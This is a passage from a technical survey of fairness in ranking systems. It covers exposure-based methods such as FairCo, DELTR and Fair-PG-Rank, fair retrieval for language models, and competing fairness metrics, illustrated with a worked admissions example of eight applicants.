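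The table shows a best solution for each condition, with utility discounted over all eight places.

| Condition | Ratio before correction | Rankings to draw from | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | 0.65 | d, b, c, f, e, k, o, l (61%) or b, d, c, f, e, k, o, l (39%) | 2.3% |
| Exposure proportional to merit | 0.91 | b, d, c, e, f, k, l, o (68%) or b, c, d, e, f, k, l, o (32%) | 0.2% |
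| Clicks proportional to merit | 0.62 | d, b, c, f, e, k, l, o (56%) or b, d, c, f, e, k, l, o (44%) | 2.1% |

With two groups, imposing either of the first two conditions always amounts to adding a fixed bonus to every score in one group and breaking some of the resulting ties at random. In this example, the bonus for equal exposure is three points, which ties d with b at 14. The bonus for exposure proportional to merit is one point, which ties d with c.

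Under the second solution, the university still interviews b, c, d and e. The solution closes the gap only by moving d from third place to second in two draws out of three, which doesn't help her or any other woman if all four people get interviews anyway. Averages over a group can also hide very unequal treatment within it. The equal-exposure solution does bring in f, but d, who already had an interview, receives 85% of the women's total gain in exposure, and k's exposure doesn't change.

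### Equity of attention for individuals

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply proportionality to each person instead of each group. They accept that a single list can't achieve it, and ask for it over a series of lists. If A(i) is the attention candidate i has received so far and R(i) is the sum of that candidate's relevance scores, then A(i)/R(i) should be the same for everyone. They scale attention and relevance to have the same total in each list, and measure unfairness as

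Σ |A(i) − R(i)|, summed over all candidates

Before each new ranking, their method assigns candidates to positions to minimise this sum while keeping discounted utility above a chosen fraction of its maximum. A candidate who received too little attention last time moves up next time.

The attention curve limits what any series of lists can achieve. If total exposure were divided among the eight applicants in proportion to their scores, b would receive 0.77 instead of 1.00, and o would receive 0.22. Even last place gives o 0.32, so no reordering can satisfy the definition if every list shows all eight people and the logarithmic curve is right. Biega and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by assuming that users look only at the first place, or only at the first five.

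Their main data were Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, with guest ratings as relevance. Repeating the same sorted list made unfairness grow steadily. Without a limit on utility loss, reordering brought unfairness close to zero at regular intervals, once each listing had been ranked at the top. Many listings had tied ratings, so the first rotations did not reduce utility. With strict limits on utility loss, unfairness sometimes began growing again, partly because the method considered only 100 listings at a time to save computation.

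In a second dataset, the method ranked people who had answered questions on Stack Exchange sites. Each person appeared in few of the roughly 20,000 searches, so evening out the attention they received took longer.

Biega and colleagues also describe cases where attention should be equal regardless of relevance, such as a list of election candidates or a ranking that a user suspects of bias but can't confidently correct.

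### A controller that learns while it ranks

A live site has to estimate merit from clicks, which depend on the order it has already shown. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes a news site that sorts articles by how often people have read them. An article that gets an early click moves up, more people see it, and it collects more clicks. Even with perfect estimates, a small difference in popularity can produce a large difference in exposure. Suppose 51% of readers want only the ten right-leaning articles and 49% want only the ten left-leaning ones. Sorting by popularity puts all the right-leaning articles on top, and under the logarithmic discount the left-leaning ones get 45% less exposure.

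Their method, FairCo, first corrects the clicks. If a quarter of users look at a given place, each click there counts four times. The estimated merit of item d after τ users is

R(d) = (1/τ) · Σ c(d, t)/p(d, t), summed over users t = 1, …, τ

where c is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that the user looked at the item. This estimate is right on average as long as every item has some chance of being seen.

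FairCo then measures, for each group, how far its average exposure per unit of merit lags behind that of the best-treated group. It sorts items by

R(d) + λ · (number of lists so far) · (the group's shortfall)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. For personalised lists, an estimate of relevance to the particular user replaces R(d) in this sum. Morik and colleagues found that λ = 0.01 worked well throughout. A larger value can make groups swing up and down, and a smaller one slows the correction.

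Suppose a site uses FairCo to rank the same eight applicants repeatedly, with their scores divided by 15 so that merit lies between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.01, the women's bonus grows by about 0.00076 per list, and d needs a bonus of 0.067 to rank above c. The first 88 lists therefore stay sorted by score. After that, c and d switch places repeatedly, and d settles at being ranked above c 68% of the time. This matches the linear program's mixture, although FairCo draws nothing at random.

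Morik and colleagues proved that, once the merit estimates have settled, the average disparity in exposure over τ lists shrinks in proportion to 1/τ. When a group's accumulated shortfall becomes large enough, the bonus outweighs any possible difference in merit and the whole group moves to the top. This keeps the accumulated shortfall bounded, so its average falls as the number of lists grows. The proof requires that placing one group entirely above another gives the higher group at least as much exposure per unit of merit as the lower one.

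FairCo was tested on 30 news articles with simulated readers, and on 100 films from five production companies with preferences estimated from real ratings. It greatly reduced unfairness with a small loss in ranking quality. In the news simulation, it stayed fair even when all the early readers leaned to one side. It also did about as well as a version of Singh and Joachims's linear program while needing much less computation. In the film data, making clicks proportional to merit could increase the disparity in exposure, so meeting one fairness condition doesn't necessarily bring a site closer to meeting the others.

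### The attention curve and the zero point

All these results depend on how much attention each position is assumed to receive. The logarithmic discount gives the eighth of eight applicants almost a third of the attention of the first, which is implausible if the university interviews only four people. Changing the assumed attention curve changes the fairness verdict for the same score-sorted list.

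| Assumed attention | Women's exposure relative to men's | Women's exposure per point relative to men's |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic discount over eight places | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Logarithmic discount, none after the fourth place | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Equal for the first four places, none after | 0.33 | 0.47 |

A large site can estimate how much exposure each position gets, but exposure may depend on more than position. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that items that stand out visually attract more attention than their position predicts. It proposes making lists with unknown exposure less likely to appear.

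Proportionality also requires a merit scale with a meaningful zero. Each of the university's three marks runs from 1 to 5, so the lowest possible score is 3. If the marks ran from 0 to 4 instead, every score would fall by three points but the ranking would stay the same. The men would average 7.5 and the women 4.5, and the women would receive 8% more exposure per point than the men. The same list would then count as slightly unfair to men, instead of slightly unfair to women.

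Singh and Joachims avoid this problem by defining relevance as a probability, which has a natural zero, unlike an admissions score. They also assume that the relevances are known, and note that biased data can produce biased estimates. Equal exposure between groups can be defined without a merit scale, though a method still needs scores to choose the best list. Other methods use an exposure-based penalty while training a ranker, and require the same choice of curve and scale.

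### Why search suits this better than admissions

Suppose the university reads its top four files with equal care and wants interviews to be proportional to merit. Women have 30 of the 72 points, so they should receive 1.67 of the four interviews on average. The best way to achieve this is to interview b, c and d and hold a lottery for the last place, which f wins with probability 2/3 and e with probability 1/3.

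On a job site with thousands of similar searches, both candidates would regularly appear in the top four. But in a single admissions round, only one of them gets an interview, and there is no later round to make up for it. The lottery gave each a fair chance by this standard, and some people would consider that enough, especially if the two-point gap between them is within the test's margin of error.

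Randomness can also annoy users. Singh and Joachims suggest using a code based on the user's identity to select the ranking, so that anyone who repeats a search sees the same list. Fairness then depends on different employers seeing different lists, but a single university would always see the same one.

In search, later exposure may not make up for a lack of exposure earlier. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022), in *Fair ranking*, point out that news loses value quickly and that a job applicant gains nothing from being shown after the vacancy is filled. Early exposure can also bring clicks that raise an item's later rank, so its effects accumulate. Patro and colleagues add that sellers might create several copies of a profile to collect more exposure, which a fairness method could reward.

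### What people want from exposure

Exposure matters because it may lead to outcomes such as a sale or an interview. Patro and colleagues warn that if employers discriminate among the people they see, distributing exposure more fairly may barely improve those outcomes.

The people and businesses in a ranking may also want different things from it. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, argue that a new brand may mainly want visibility, while an established one may care more about sales. Let v_e be the value a seller places on being seen and v_b the value of a sale. A seller's expected gain from a list is

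G = Σ p(j) · (v_e + r · v_b), summed over the seller's items

where p(j) is the chance that a user looks at the item's place and r is the item's relevance. Each seller also has a target y, and fairness means that G/y is the same for every seller. Exposure proportional to merit is the special case in which only being seen has value and the target is average relevance.

Their algorithm, EquityRank, gives more weight to items whose sellers are behind their targets. On three of four sets of product and business reviews, one version had the lowest unfairness of any method. On the musical instruments data, its unfairness was 0.10, compared with about 4,000 for FairCo, which was designed for a different goal. When Tu and colleagues gave FairCo the new definition of fairness, its unfairness fell to 0.29, so most of the difference came from the definition.

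EquityRank was clearly better at giving sellers the kind of benefit they valued. The correlation between what sellers valued and what they received was 0.51 to 0.85, compared with at most 0.32 for the earlier methods. However, Tu and colleagues had no data on real sellers' needs, so they generated them at random. Their results show that an algorithm can serve stated needs, but not that sellers would state them honestly. Tu and colleagues also suggest that sellers who pay higher promotional fees could have higher targets, which would let sellers pay to change what counts as fair.

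In a related argument about dating sites, Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* that users with few matches are more likely to leave, and that the first few matches increase their chance of staying the most. Their method, MRet, estimates how each user's chance of staying depends on the number of matches, then makes the recommendations that most increase this chance for both sides.

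In a simulation based on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from a Japanese dating site, MRet kept the most users. FairCo kept fewer than a method that only maximised matches, because matches were rare and distributing exposure more evenly produced too few of them. This is good evidence that fair exposure doesn't guarantee satisfied users. It is a weaker argument against fairness, because a site that maximises retention has no reason to help someone who would stay anyway or who would leave whatever it did.

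### Choosing what a language model reads

Many AI systems search a collection of documents and pass the top few to a language model, which writes an answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. A document that doesn't reach the model can't appear in the answer, so the cut-off is much sharper than it is for a person scrolling through results.

Kim and Diaz (2024), in *Towards Fair RAG*, brought randomised rankings to this setting. Their method draws the documents at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to come first, so that similarly relevant documents share exposure. Tikoo (2026), in *Towards FairRAG*, compared it with three other methods on 4,800 Wikipedia biographies, half of them about women. GPT-4o-mini received five biographies at a time and had to name role models or leading figures in a field. The last column of the table shows the share of people in the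 answers whom the model correctly cited from those biographies.

| Method | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of people cited | Correctly cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by relevance | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Random draws based on relevance | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| About half women among the five | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Random draws adjusted towards equal exposure | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

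Randomising the rankings did not by itself help the women, because the rankings were drawn according to relevance scores that already favoured men. Balancing the numbers of women and men still left women with well under half the exposure. For example, if two women take the fourth and fifth of five places, they get only 28% of the total exposure under the logarithmic discount.

The adjusted draws equalised exposure, but women then made up 63% of the people cited, and correct citations fell sharply. This was a small study of one older model, with 80 trials per method. For this task, choosing about half women kept the answers as accurate as sorting by relevance did, and it may be the better compromise if the model gives similar weight to all five documents.

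Reordering results can't help a document that the search system rarely finds. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes people and things that retrieval systems expose less than their relevance warrants, whatever the query. Its method predicts which people and things will be underexposed, then adds versions of their documents that include short clarifications from a reference source, so that searches are more likely to find them.

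## Putting an unfairness penalty into training

A ranker can learn a bias from past candidates before it produces any ranking to correct. *Fairness in Ranking, Part II* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich) shows this with the eight applicants. Suppose a model trains on b, c, e, f, k and o, then ranks d and l. The three men in the training data all score higher than the three women, so the model may learn that being male predicts a high score. It could then rank l above d, although she has 11 points and he has 6.

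Zehlike and Castillo (2018), in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, try to prevent this during training. Their method, DELTR, finalised in 2020, adds a penalty for unequal exposure to the loss that the ranker minimises.

### The loss and the penalty

DELTR extends ListNet, the ranking model that Yang and colleagues trained on counterfactual scores. ListNet is a listwise method, which means that it compares a whole predicted list with the correct one. Comparing every possible order would take too long, so it considers only each candidate's chance of coming first. If s(i) is the score that the model gives candidate i, that chance is

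P(i) = e^s(i) / Σ e^s(j), summed over all candidates j

The training labels, such as past students' grades, give a second set of chances, Q(i), by the same formula. The loss is lowest when the two sets match:

L = −Σ Q(i) · log P(i), summed over all candidates i

DELTR treats P(i) as the candidate's exposure, up to a constant, and defines unfairness as

U = max(0, average exposure of the other group − average exposure of the protected group)²

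Training then minimises L + γU. The score is a weighted sum of the candidate's features, and gradient descent adjusts the weights.

Suppose a model scores each of the eight applicants by their average mark, which is a third of their total. There is then a 74% chance that a man takes first place, and U is 0.015. If sex is one of the features, giving it a weight can lower U by adding the same bonus to every woman's score. U reaches zero when the bonus is worth 3.2 points on the total. The top four are then d, b, c and f.

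The penalty applies only when women have less exposure than men, so it does nothing if men are the group with too little. Once exposure is equal, U is zero and training optimizes only for accuracy. Zehlike and Castillo confirmed with artificial data that even a very large γ does not push women's exposure above men's.

The weight γ determines how much accuracy training trades for a smaller gap. In the example, L is at least 1.66, so γ would have to be about 110 for the penalty to match it. In longer lists, everyone's chance of coming first is smaller, and squaring the gap shrinks it further. The experiments therefore used values of γ from 3,000 to 50 million. The researchers chose these by comparing the sizes of L and U, and had no systematic way to set them.

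A weakness of measuring exposure by the chance of coming first is that it depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. If the model used total marks instead of averages, the order would be the same, but the men's chance of first place would rise from 74% to 96%. A model can therefore reduce the penalty by moving all its scores closer together, without changing anyone's place. The accuracy term counteracts this, but less effectively as γ grows.

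### Experts, engineers and law students

A longer version of the paper, by Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018), describes five experiments on three datasets. Bias enters each dataset differently.

The first contains emails from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, and the task is to find experts on 60 topics. The researchers inserted the bias themselves by ordering each training list with male experts first, then female experts, then other men, then other women. The judgements of expertise were correct, but women always came after men with the same level of expertise.

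The second covers five years of engineering students in Chile. The ranker predicts first-year grades from school grades and admission tests. Women had lower test results and lower university grades than men. Students from public schools also had lower test results, but they got better university grades than private-school students with the same results, possibly because reaching those results from a weaker school takes more ability or persistence.

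The third dataset covers American law students, and the ranker predicts their first-year grades from their school grades and law admission test results. Women's results were slightly lower than men's, and Black students had lower school grades and test results than White students.

The researchers compared DELTR with two ordinary ListNet rankers, one with the protected attribute among its features and one without. They also used FA*IR to reorder the training data and, separately, to re-rank an ordinary ranker's output. They measured accuracy by how closely a ranking matched the order of students' actual grades or, for W3C, by the number of true experts in the top ten.

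| Data and protected group | Group's share | More accurate ordinary ranker | Result with DELTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3C, women | 10.5% | Without gender | More accurate and more equal than the ranker with gender, but less accurate than the one without |
| Engineering, women | 20% | With gender, slightly | Small γ: similar accuracy, more exposure for women. Large γ: nearly equal exposure, lower accuracy |
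| Engineering, public schools | 35% | With school type | Same as the ranker with school type |
| Law, women | 44% | With gender, marginally | Small γ: slightly lower accuracy, much more exposure. Large γ: about as accurate as the ranker without gender |
| Law, Black students | 6% | Without race | More exposure than with race, but less accurate than the ranker without it |

The ordinary rankers that used the protected attribute sometimes exaggerated the bias in their data. In the W3C test, one ranked all the women last, including the experts. In the law test, another ranked all the Black students last, including those with good grades and test scores.

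Accuracy and exposure rose together in two of the five experiments. In the W3C data, the penalty counteracted a pattern unrelated to expertise, though removing gender did so more effectively. In the public-school experiment, the improvement came from including school type, which let the ranker account for the same test result predicting better grades for public-school students. The penalty contributed nothing because these students already had more exposure than the others.

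DELTR was therefore never clearly more accurate than the better of the two ordinary rankers. Its advantage is that the user doesn't have to know which of the two is better. Testing both on held-out data would often show this, but not if the test labels contain the same bias as the training labels.

The detailed results are more mixed than the paper's abstract, which says that DELTR beat FA*IR on both accuracy and exposure in every experiment. In the W3C test, FA*IR gave women more exposure than DELTR when it re-ranked the output with a high enough target, but it lost some accuracy. It also gave Black law students slightly more exposure than DELTR did with a small γ. For women in engineering, DELTR lost less accuracy than FA*IR in coming close to equal exposure.

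Reordering the training data was the least reliable approach. FA*IR changed nothing when the target was low. When the target was 0.1 above women's share of the W3C data, the ranker trained on the reordered data learned to put women first because of their gender, and its accuracy fell sharply.

### Learning a randomised ranker

DELTR's penalty depends only on the chance of first place and does not account for merit. Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, train a randomised ranker with the aim that candidates' exposure over the whole list follows their merit. Their algorithm, Fair-PG-Rank, draws the first candidate with the same probabilities P(i) as above, then draws the next from those who remain, and so on. With the average marks as scores, b comes first 40% of the time, and c then comes second 35% of the time.

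Training maximises

average utility − λ · average disparity

over the training lists. A list's disparity is

D = max(0, exposure per unit of merit of the group with more merit − the same for the other group)

This penalty is also one-sided, but for a different reason. Exact proportionality can be impossible, as it was for the eight applicants as individuals, so Singh and Joachims penalise only excess exposure for the group with higher average merit. If that group were women and a ranker placed them too low, D would be zero, and only the utility term would move them up.

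Ordinary gradient descent struggles with rankings because a small change in the weights usually leaves the order unchanged. Policy-gradient training avoids this by adjusting the probabilities of rankings. If π(r) is the probability of ranking r and Δ(r) its utility, then

gradient of expected utility = average of Δ(r) · gradient of log π(r)

where the average is over rankings drawn from the model. In practice the algorithm draws a few rankings for each training list and makes those with above-average utility more likely. It treats disparity similarly.

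Singh and Joachims tested Fair-PG-Rank in a simulation with 100 lists of ten candidates, about two of them in each list from a minority. A candidate's relevance was the sum of two features (capped at 5), but the second feature was always recorded as zero for the minority. As λ increased, Fair-PG-Rank gave the faulty feature less weight and made its rankings more random, which reduced the disparity. Singh and Joachims also tried their 2018 linear program, which takes estimated relevance as given. Those estimates understated the minority's merit, so enforcing proportional exposure more strictly made the rankings less fair.

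DELTR had little effect on disparity in this test, possibly because of the weakness in its exposure measure. However, Stoyanovich and colleagues doubt that comparing the two methods is very meaningful. DELTR aims for equal exposure regardless of the labels, while Fair-PG-Rank assumes the labels are accurate and aims for exposure in proportion to them.

On real data, Fair-PG-Rank reduced disparity between men and women in lists made from the German credit records. On web-search data from Yahoo, disparity between individual documents eventually fell to zero as λ rose, with some loss of ranking quality. Without a penalty, the method was about as accurate as standard rankers. Its linear version scored 0.761 on a quality measure with a maximum of 1, against 0.759 for an established linear method. Its neural network version scored 0.771, against 0.790 for a method based on decision trees.

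*Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of training easier by estimating every document's expected exposure in a form that standard machine-learning software can differentiate. A programmer can then write almost any exposure-based goal in a few lines of code, whether for relevance, fairness or imitating another ranker. For each place in a sampled ranking, the method uses the probabilities of all the documents that could have gone there, not only the one drawn.

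With 100 sampled rankings per estimate, the method scored 0.4815 for relevance on one set of web searches, compared with 0.4788 for the best alternative. It often needed about a third as many passes through the data. On a second set, the final scores were almost the same. For the three fairness goals, Oosterhuis and colleagues found no meaningful difference in results between their method and a simpler one, so the benefit was easier programming. These goals compared individual documents, and none of the tests involved protected groups. The researchers later found an error in their gradient formula and published a correction without rerunning the experiments, so all these figures come from the faulty version.

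### What training can't promise

A ranker trained with an unfairness penalty sorts candidates once, and no later step moves anyone to meet a target. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) argues that correcting a list after training makes it hard to get the best quality for a given level of fairness. But if the estimates of merit are right, correcting the list with the 2018 linear program already gives the best compromise. Training with a penalty has the advantage when it can improve the estimates, as in the simulation with the faulty feature.

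The disadvantage is that DELTR applies weights learned from old rankings without checking the new ones, whereas FA*IR can count the women in each new ranking and add more if needed. Suppose the university keeps the bonus of 3.2 points, and the next year's men have the same scores as before but each woman scores three points higher. The women's average now equals the men's, and the university would interview two of each if it sorted by score alone. With the bonus, it interviews three women and one man. The penalty would have prevented this in training, but it has no effect once the weights are fixed. Zehlike and colleagues claim that DELTR rules out reverse discrimination by design, but this holds only for the lists it trains on.

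With enough similar lists to train on, average results carry over to new lists. In the Yahoo experiment, utility and disparity were nearly identical on 19,944 training searches and 6,983 new ones. *Fairness Through Regularization for Learning to Rank* (2021) also reports much fairer predictions on two datasets after training with penalties, often with little or no loss of quality. But a particular list can still be unfair when the average is good, and admissions offer few lists to learn from. The engineering rankers were trained on four years of students and tested on one new year at a time, and the law data were a single list split in two. The mathematical guarantee in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* is only that training converges, so it doesn't cover fairness on new lists.

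The effect of a training penalty is also harder to see than the effect of re-ranking, which shows exactly who moved. Stoyanovich and colleagues note that seeing what the penalty did would require training a second model without it and comparing the two. A university that changed its mind about γ would also have to retrain the model.

### Group labels and training labels

DELTR needs each person's group during training and handles one attribute with two values. If that attribute is one of the model's features, as in the main experiments, DELTR also needs it to rank new people. The example that comes with its Python package on PyPI includes the gender of each new person to be ranked. Fair-PG-Rank needs group labels during training to compute D for groups, but its model can rank new people without them, as it did in the simulation. Its version for individuals needs no group labels.

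DELTR could also leave sex out of the features and use it only in the penalty, but it could then change the ranking only through the weights it gives the marks. To rank f above e, its weights for the two tests would have to add up to less than zero, so a higher mark on at least one test would lower an applicant's score.

Zehlike and colleagues argue that training with a penalty fits the *Ricci* decision better than re-ranking does, because it accounts for the effect on groups while the test is being designed. Their argument is more convincing for a ranker that doesn't use the group label after training than for one that adds points for sex.

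All these methods use the training labels as a measure of utility. When DELTR loses accuracy, its ranking agrees less with first-year grades, which is a real loss only if the grades measure what the university values. DELTR's penalty doesn't use the labels, so it favours equal exposure even if they are biased, but the accuracy term still pulls the model towards them. Fair-PG-Rank uses the labels to measure both utility and merit. It could detect the faulty feature in the simulation only because the minority's relevance labels were correct.

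When the labels are clicks, *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* (Yadav, Du and Joachims, 2019) corrects for position bias in estimating both utility and merit, as FairCo does. Its ranker learned accurate and fair rankings from biased clicks. But if employers who see a woman's profile are less likely to click on it than on a man's, the corrected labels will still rate women as less relevant.

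## Why measures of ranking fairness disagree

A method that penalises or limits unfairness needs a formula to measure it. DELTR and FairCo use exposure, but researchers have proposed many other formulas, and the choice of formula can change which of two rankings counts as fairer. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues sort these formulas into four kinds: prefix, exposure, pairwise and probabilistic. Probabilistic formulas compare a ranking with a random process, as FA*IR does.

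### Prefixes, attention and pairs

Prefix measures compare a group's share of the first i places with its share of the pool, at several depths. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, introduced three of them. The best known is rKL:

rKL = (1/Z) · Σ D(i)/log₂(i), summed over the chosen depths i

D(i) = Σ P(g, i) · log₂(P(g, i)/Q(g)), summed over all groups g

Here P(g, i) is group g's share of the first i places, and Q(g) is its share of the pool. D(i) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and Z is the largest value the sum can take. A value of 0 means exact proportionality at every chosen depth, and 1 is the worst possible result.

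Yang and Stoyanovich checked at every tenth place, which is too coarse for eight applicants. At depths of 2, 4, 6 and 8, women hold 0%, 25%, 50% and 50% of the places in the score-sorted list. The divergences are 1, 0.19, 0 and 0, which give an rKL of 0.71. If the university checks only at depths 4 and 8, rKL falls to 0.19.

The other two measures replace the divergence with something simpler. rND uses the absolute gap between the two shares, and rRD uses the gap between the ratios of protected to other candidates. When Yang and Stoyanovich ranked COMPAS defendants by prior arrests, with race as the protected attribute, rND was 0.23 but rKL was only 0.04. The scores differ partly because the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the gap when the gap is small. rRD has a more basic flaw, which is that it can give opposite prefixes the same ratio. If women are the protected group, a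 prefix with no men would require dividing by zero, so the measure's designers set the ratio to zero, which is also the ratio for a prefix with no women. They recommend rRD only for disadvantaged groups that make up at most half the pool.

LinkedIn's skew at a single depth k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the top k to its target share. For women, it is ln(0.25/0.5) = −0.69 in the top four and minus infinity in the top two, which include no women.

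Attention-weighted measures calculate the share of total attention that goes to a group's places. Under the logarithmic discount, women receive 1.56 of 3.95 units, or 39%, compared with a target of 50%. If half of the remaining readers stopped at each place, women's share would be 18%.

Pairwise measures ignore depth altogether. Pairwise statistical parity is

(pairs in which the protected candidate ranks higher − pairs in which the other ranks higher)/all mixed pairs

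For the score-sorted list, this is (4 − 12)/16 = −0.5. It runs from −1, when every woman ranks below every man, to 1.

The original list falls short of parity by all these measures, but they disagree about which change would help most.

| Ranking | Women in top four | rKL | Women's share of attention | Pairs in which the woman ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, c, d, e, f, k, l, o (by score) | 1 | 0.71 | 39% | 4 of 16 |
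| b, d, c, f, e, k, l, o | 2 | 0 | 44% | 6 of 16 |
| d, b, c, e, f, k, o, l | 1 | 0.06 | 53% | 7 of 16 |
| b, c, d, f, k, o, e, l | 2 | 0.67 | 42% | 8 of 16 |

Each of the last three rankings is the fairest of the four by one measure. The second alternates men and women, so it is proportional at every depth checked, but a man comes first in each pair of places. In the third, d receives a quarter of all attention just by being first, but this hardly helps the women if three of the four interviews still go to men. The fourth has perfect pairwise parity because two men at the bottom balance two at the top.

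### When they agree

Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner (2021), in *Measuring Group Advantage*, proved that this conflict disappears if a group's chance of holding a place only falls, or only rises, from the top of the list to the bottom. In that case, on average over many rankings, rND, rRD, rKL, an exposure measure and a pairwise measure all reach their minimum at the same point, so minimising one minimises the rest. Skew is an exception because it keeps falling below zero as a group becomes more under-represented.

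The fourth ranking in the table breaks the smoothness assumption because women are missing from the top and concentrated in the middle. Employers could produce the same pattern by promoting women readily up to a certain level and no further. In the doctoral thesis *Ranking for Decision Making*, Kuhlman (2020) considers lists that reserve the top places for the favoured group and finds that the measures can give different results when the smoothness assumption fails.

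Kuhlman and colleagues test the assumption statistically by finding the smooth pattern closest to the observed rankings and checking whether the remaining differences are larger than chance would explain. They applied the test to weekly rankings of American football quarterbacks by about 90 experts, with the quarterbacks grouped by conference, and the rankings passed in ten of 15 weeks. Passing means only that the test found no clear violation, and with a small sample it could easily miss a real one. The test is therefore more useful for detecting when the theorem may not apply than for justifying its use.

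### Thirteen properties

Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, listed 13 properties that a measure might need and used proofs and experiments to check 11 measures against them. The measures were the three prefix measures, six exposure measures, one attention-weighted measure and pairwise parity. The table omits the two properties that concern relevance scores, which only four of the measures use.

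| Property | Prefix | Attention-weighted | Exposure | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows which group is behind | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has fixed limits | Yes | Yes | Only the plain difference | Yes |
| Always improves when a protected candidate trades places with a higher-placed, no more relevant candidate from the other group | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives more weight to changes near the top | No | No | Yes | No |
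| Treats random rankings as fair on average | No | No | Differences yes, ratios no | Yes |
| Has the same extremes for any list length | No | No | No | Yes |
| Has the same extremes for any group sizes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Treats the worst case for each group as equally unfair | No | No | No | Yes |
| Meets three conditions for lists that show only part of the pool | No | No | Yes | Not applicable |

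The failures on list length and group size matter most in practice. Schumacher and colleagues varied the length from 20 to 500 places and the protected group's share from 10% to 90%, always placing the whole group first or last. Only pairwise parity stayed constant. For example, if women make up half a list and all rank last, the difference in average exposure is −0.29 for eight people but about −0.10 for 100. An auditor comparing the two figures would wrongly conclude that the longer list was fairer.

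Group size matters because a small group's share can't fall far. If a group makes up 20% of the pool, leaving it out of the top ten creates a gap of 0.2 between its share of the top ten and its share of the pool, while filling the top ten with its members creates a gap of 0.8. Kuhlman and colleagues found that rND, rKL and their exposure measure gave only about 0.5 out of a possible 1 when a minority of this size ranked entirely last, while the pairwise measure gave 1. They therefore recommend the pairwise measure for auditing, especially when the protected group is small.

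The attention-weighted measure can also give similar values to very different rankings. Schumacher and colleagues used a version based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in which 1 means perfectly fair. With base-2 logarithms, the score-sorted list of eight applicants gets 0.99, and a list with all four women at the bottom gets 0.98.

Pairwise parity has the opposite weakness. Swapping c and d near the top improves it exactly as much as swapping l and o in the last two places, although the second swap cannot affect who gets interviewed. Pairwise parity also requires a ranking of the whole pool, so it cannot assess a search engine that returns 20 documents out of millions.

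For such partial lists, two of the three conditions compare a list whose only protected candidate is in first place with a list whose bottom half consists of protected candidates. The first list should count as fairer when the lists are short, and the second when they are long. The exposure measures rate the first list as fairer at four places and the second as fairer at six, because two protected candidates at the bottom of a list of four get less total attention than one in first place, while three at the bottom of a list of six get more. Under the third condition, adding an unprotected candidate at the end should always lower fairness.

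Some of the failures in the table are design choices more than defects. The prefix and attention-weighted measures give the distance from a target, so they can't show which group is behind. If women already have too many of the top places, moving another woman up should increase the distance, but that increase violates the third property in the table.

The proof that the attention-weighted measure doesn't give more weight to the top is similar. In a list of six, one group's share of attention is 1.1 percentage points above its target. Swapping the third and fourth places overshoots the target and leaves the share 1.0 points below it, almost as far away as before. Swapping the fifth and sixth moves less attention and brings the share almost exactly to the target. Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable measure doesn't need every property, and that training a model requires a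 measure whose best value is its minimum or maximum.

The two remaining properties concern relevance scores, which four of the measures use. The two that compare clicks change when a more relevant candidate moves above a less relevant one in the same group, but the two that compare exposure with merit don't. All four change when every relevance score rises by the same constant. Schumacher and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia articles from a 2021 search competition, and for two of the five topics shown, the shift reversed which group appeared to be behind. Moving the zero point of the university's marks caused the same problem for exposure proportional to merit.

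### Real systems and missing labels

Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, applied a range of measures to four book recommenders on GoodReads, with women authors as the protected group. They also applied them to the systems entered in three scholarly search tasks (14, 23 and five entries), with authors grouped by economic development. The measures ordered the systems differently, and pairs of measures that agreed on one task often disagreed on another. Two of the comparisons had only four or five systems, so some of this inconsistency could be chance.

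Raj and Ekstrand had to drop the prefix measures because group labels were missing. The usual formula scores a list with fewer than ten labelled items as perfectly fair, and Z is hard to calculate without knowing everyone's group. Exposure ratios become infinite if a list includes nobody from the dominant group. Most other measures can leave unlabelled people out or treat them as a separate group. In *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments*, Kırnap, Ekstrand and colleagues (2021) developed a way to estimate four measures by labelling only a sample of the items.

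Raj and Ekstrand also turned FA*IR's test into a measure by averaging its probabilities over all prefixes, with 1 as the best value. The score-sorted list of applicants gets 0.48, but even a series of fair coin tosses would average only about 0.65.

Raj and Ekstrand's later paper, *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (2022), also analyzes how much the results depend on settings such as list length and the attention curve. The attention-weighted measure was among the most sensitive. A simple ratio of exposure and a group version of the attention measure by Biega and colleagues were less sensitive.

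In their preprint, Raj and Ekstrand recommend the attention-weighted measure for single rankings, even though it has only one of Schumacher and colleagues' properties. It handles several groups, uncertain group membership and any target, which all matter with real data. Schumacher and colleagues considered only two groups with known members. An analyst who needs to compare lists of different lengths should give their results more weight, but one with five ethnic groups and incomplete records may have to accept the attention-weighted measure's flaws.

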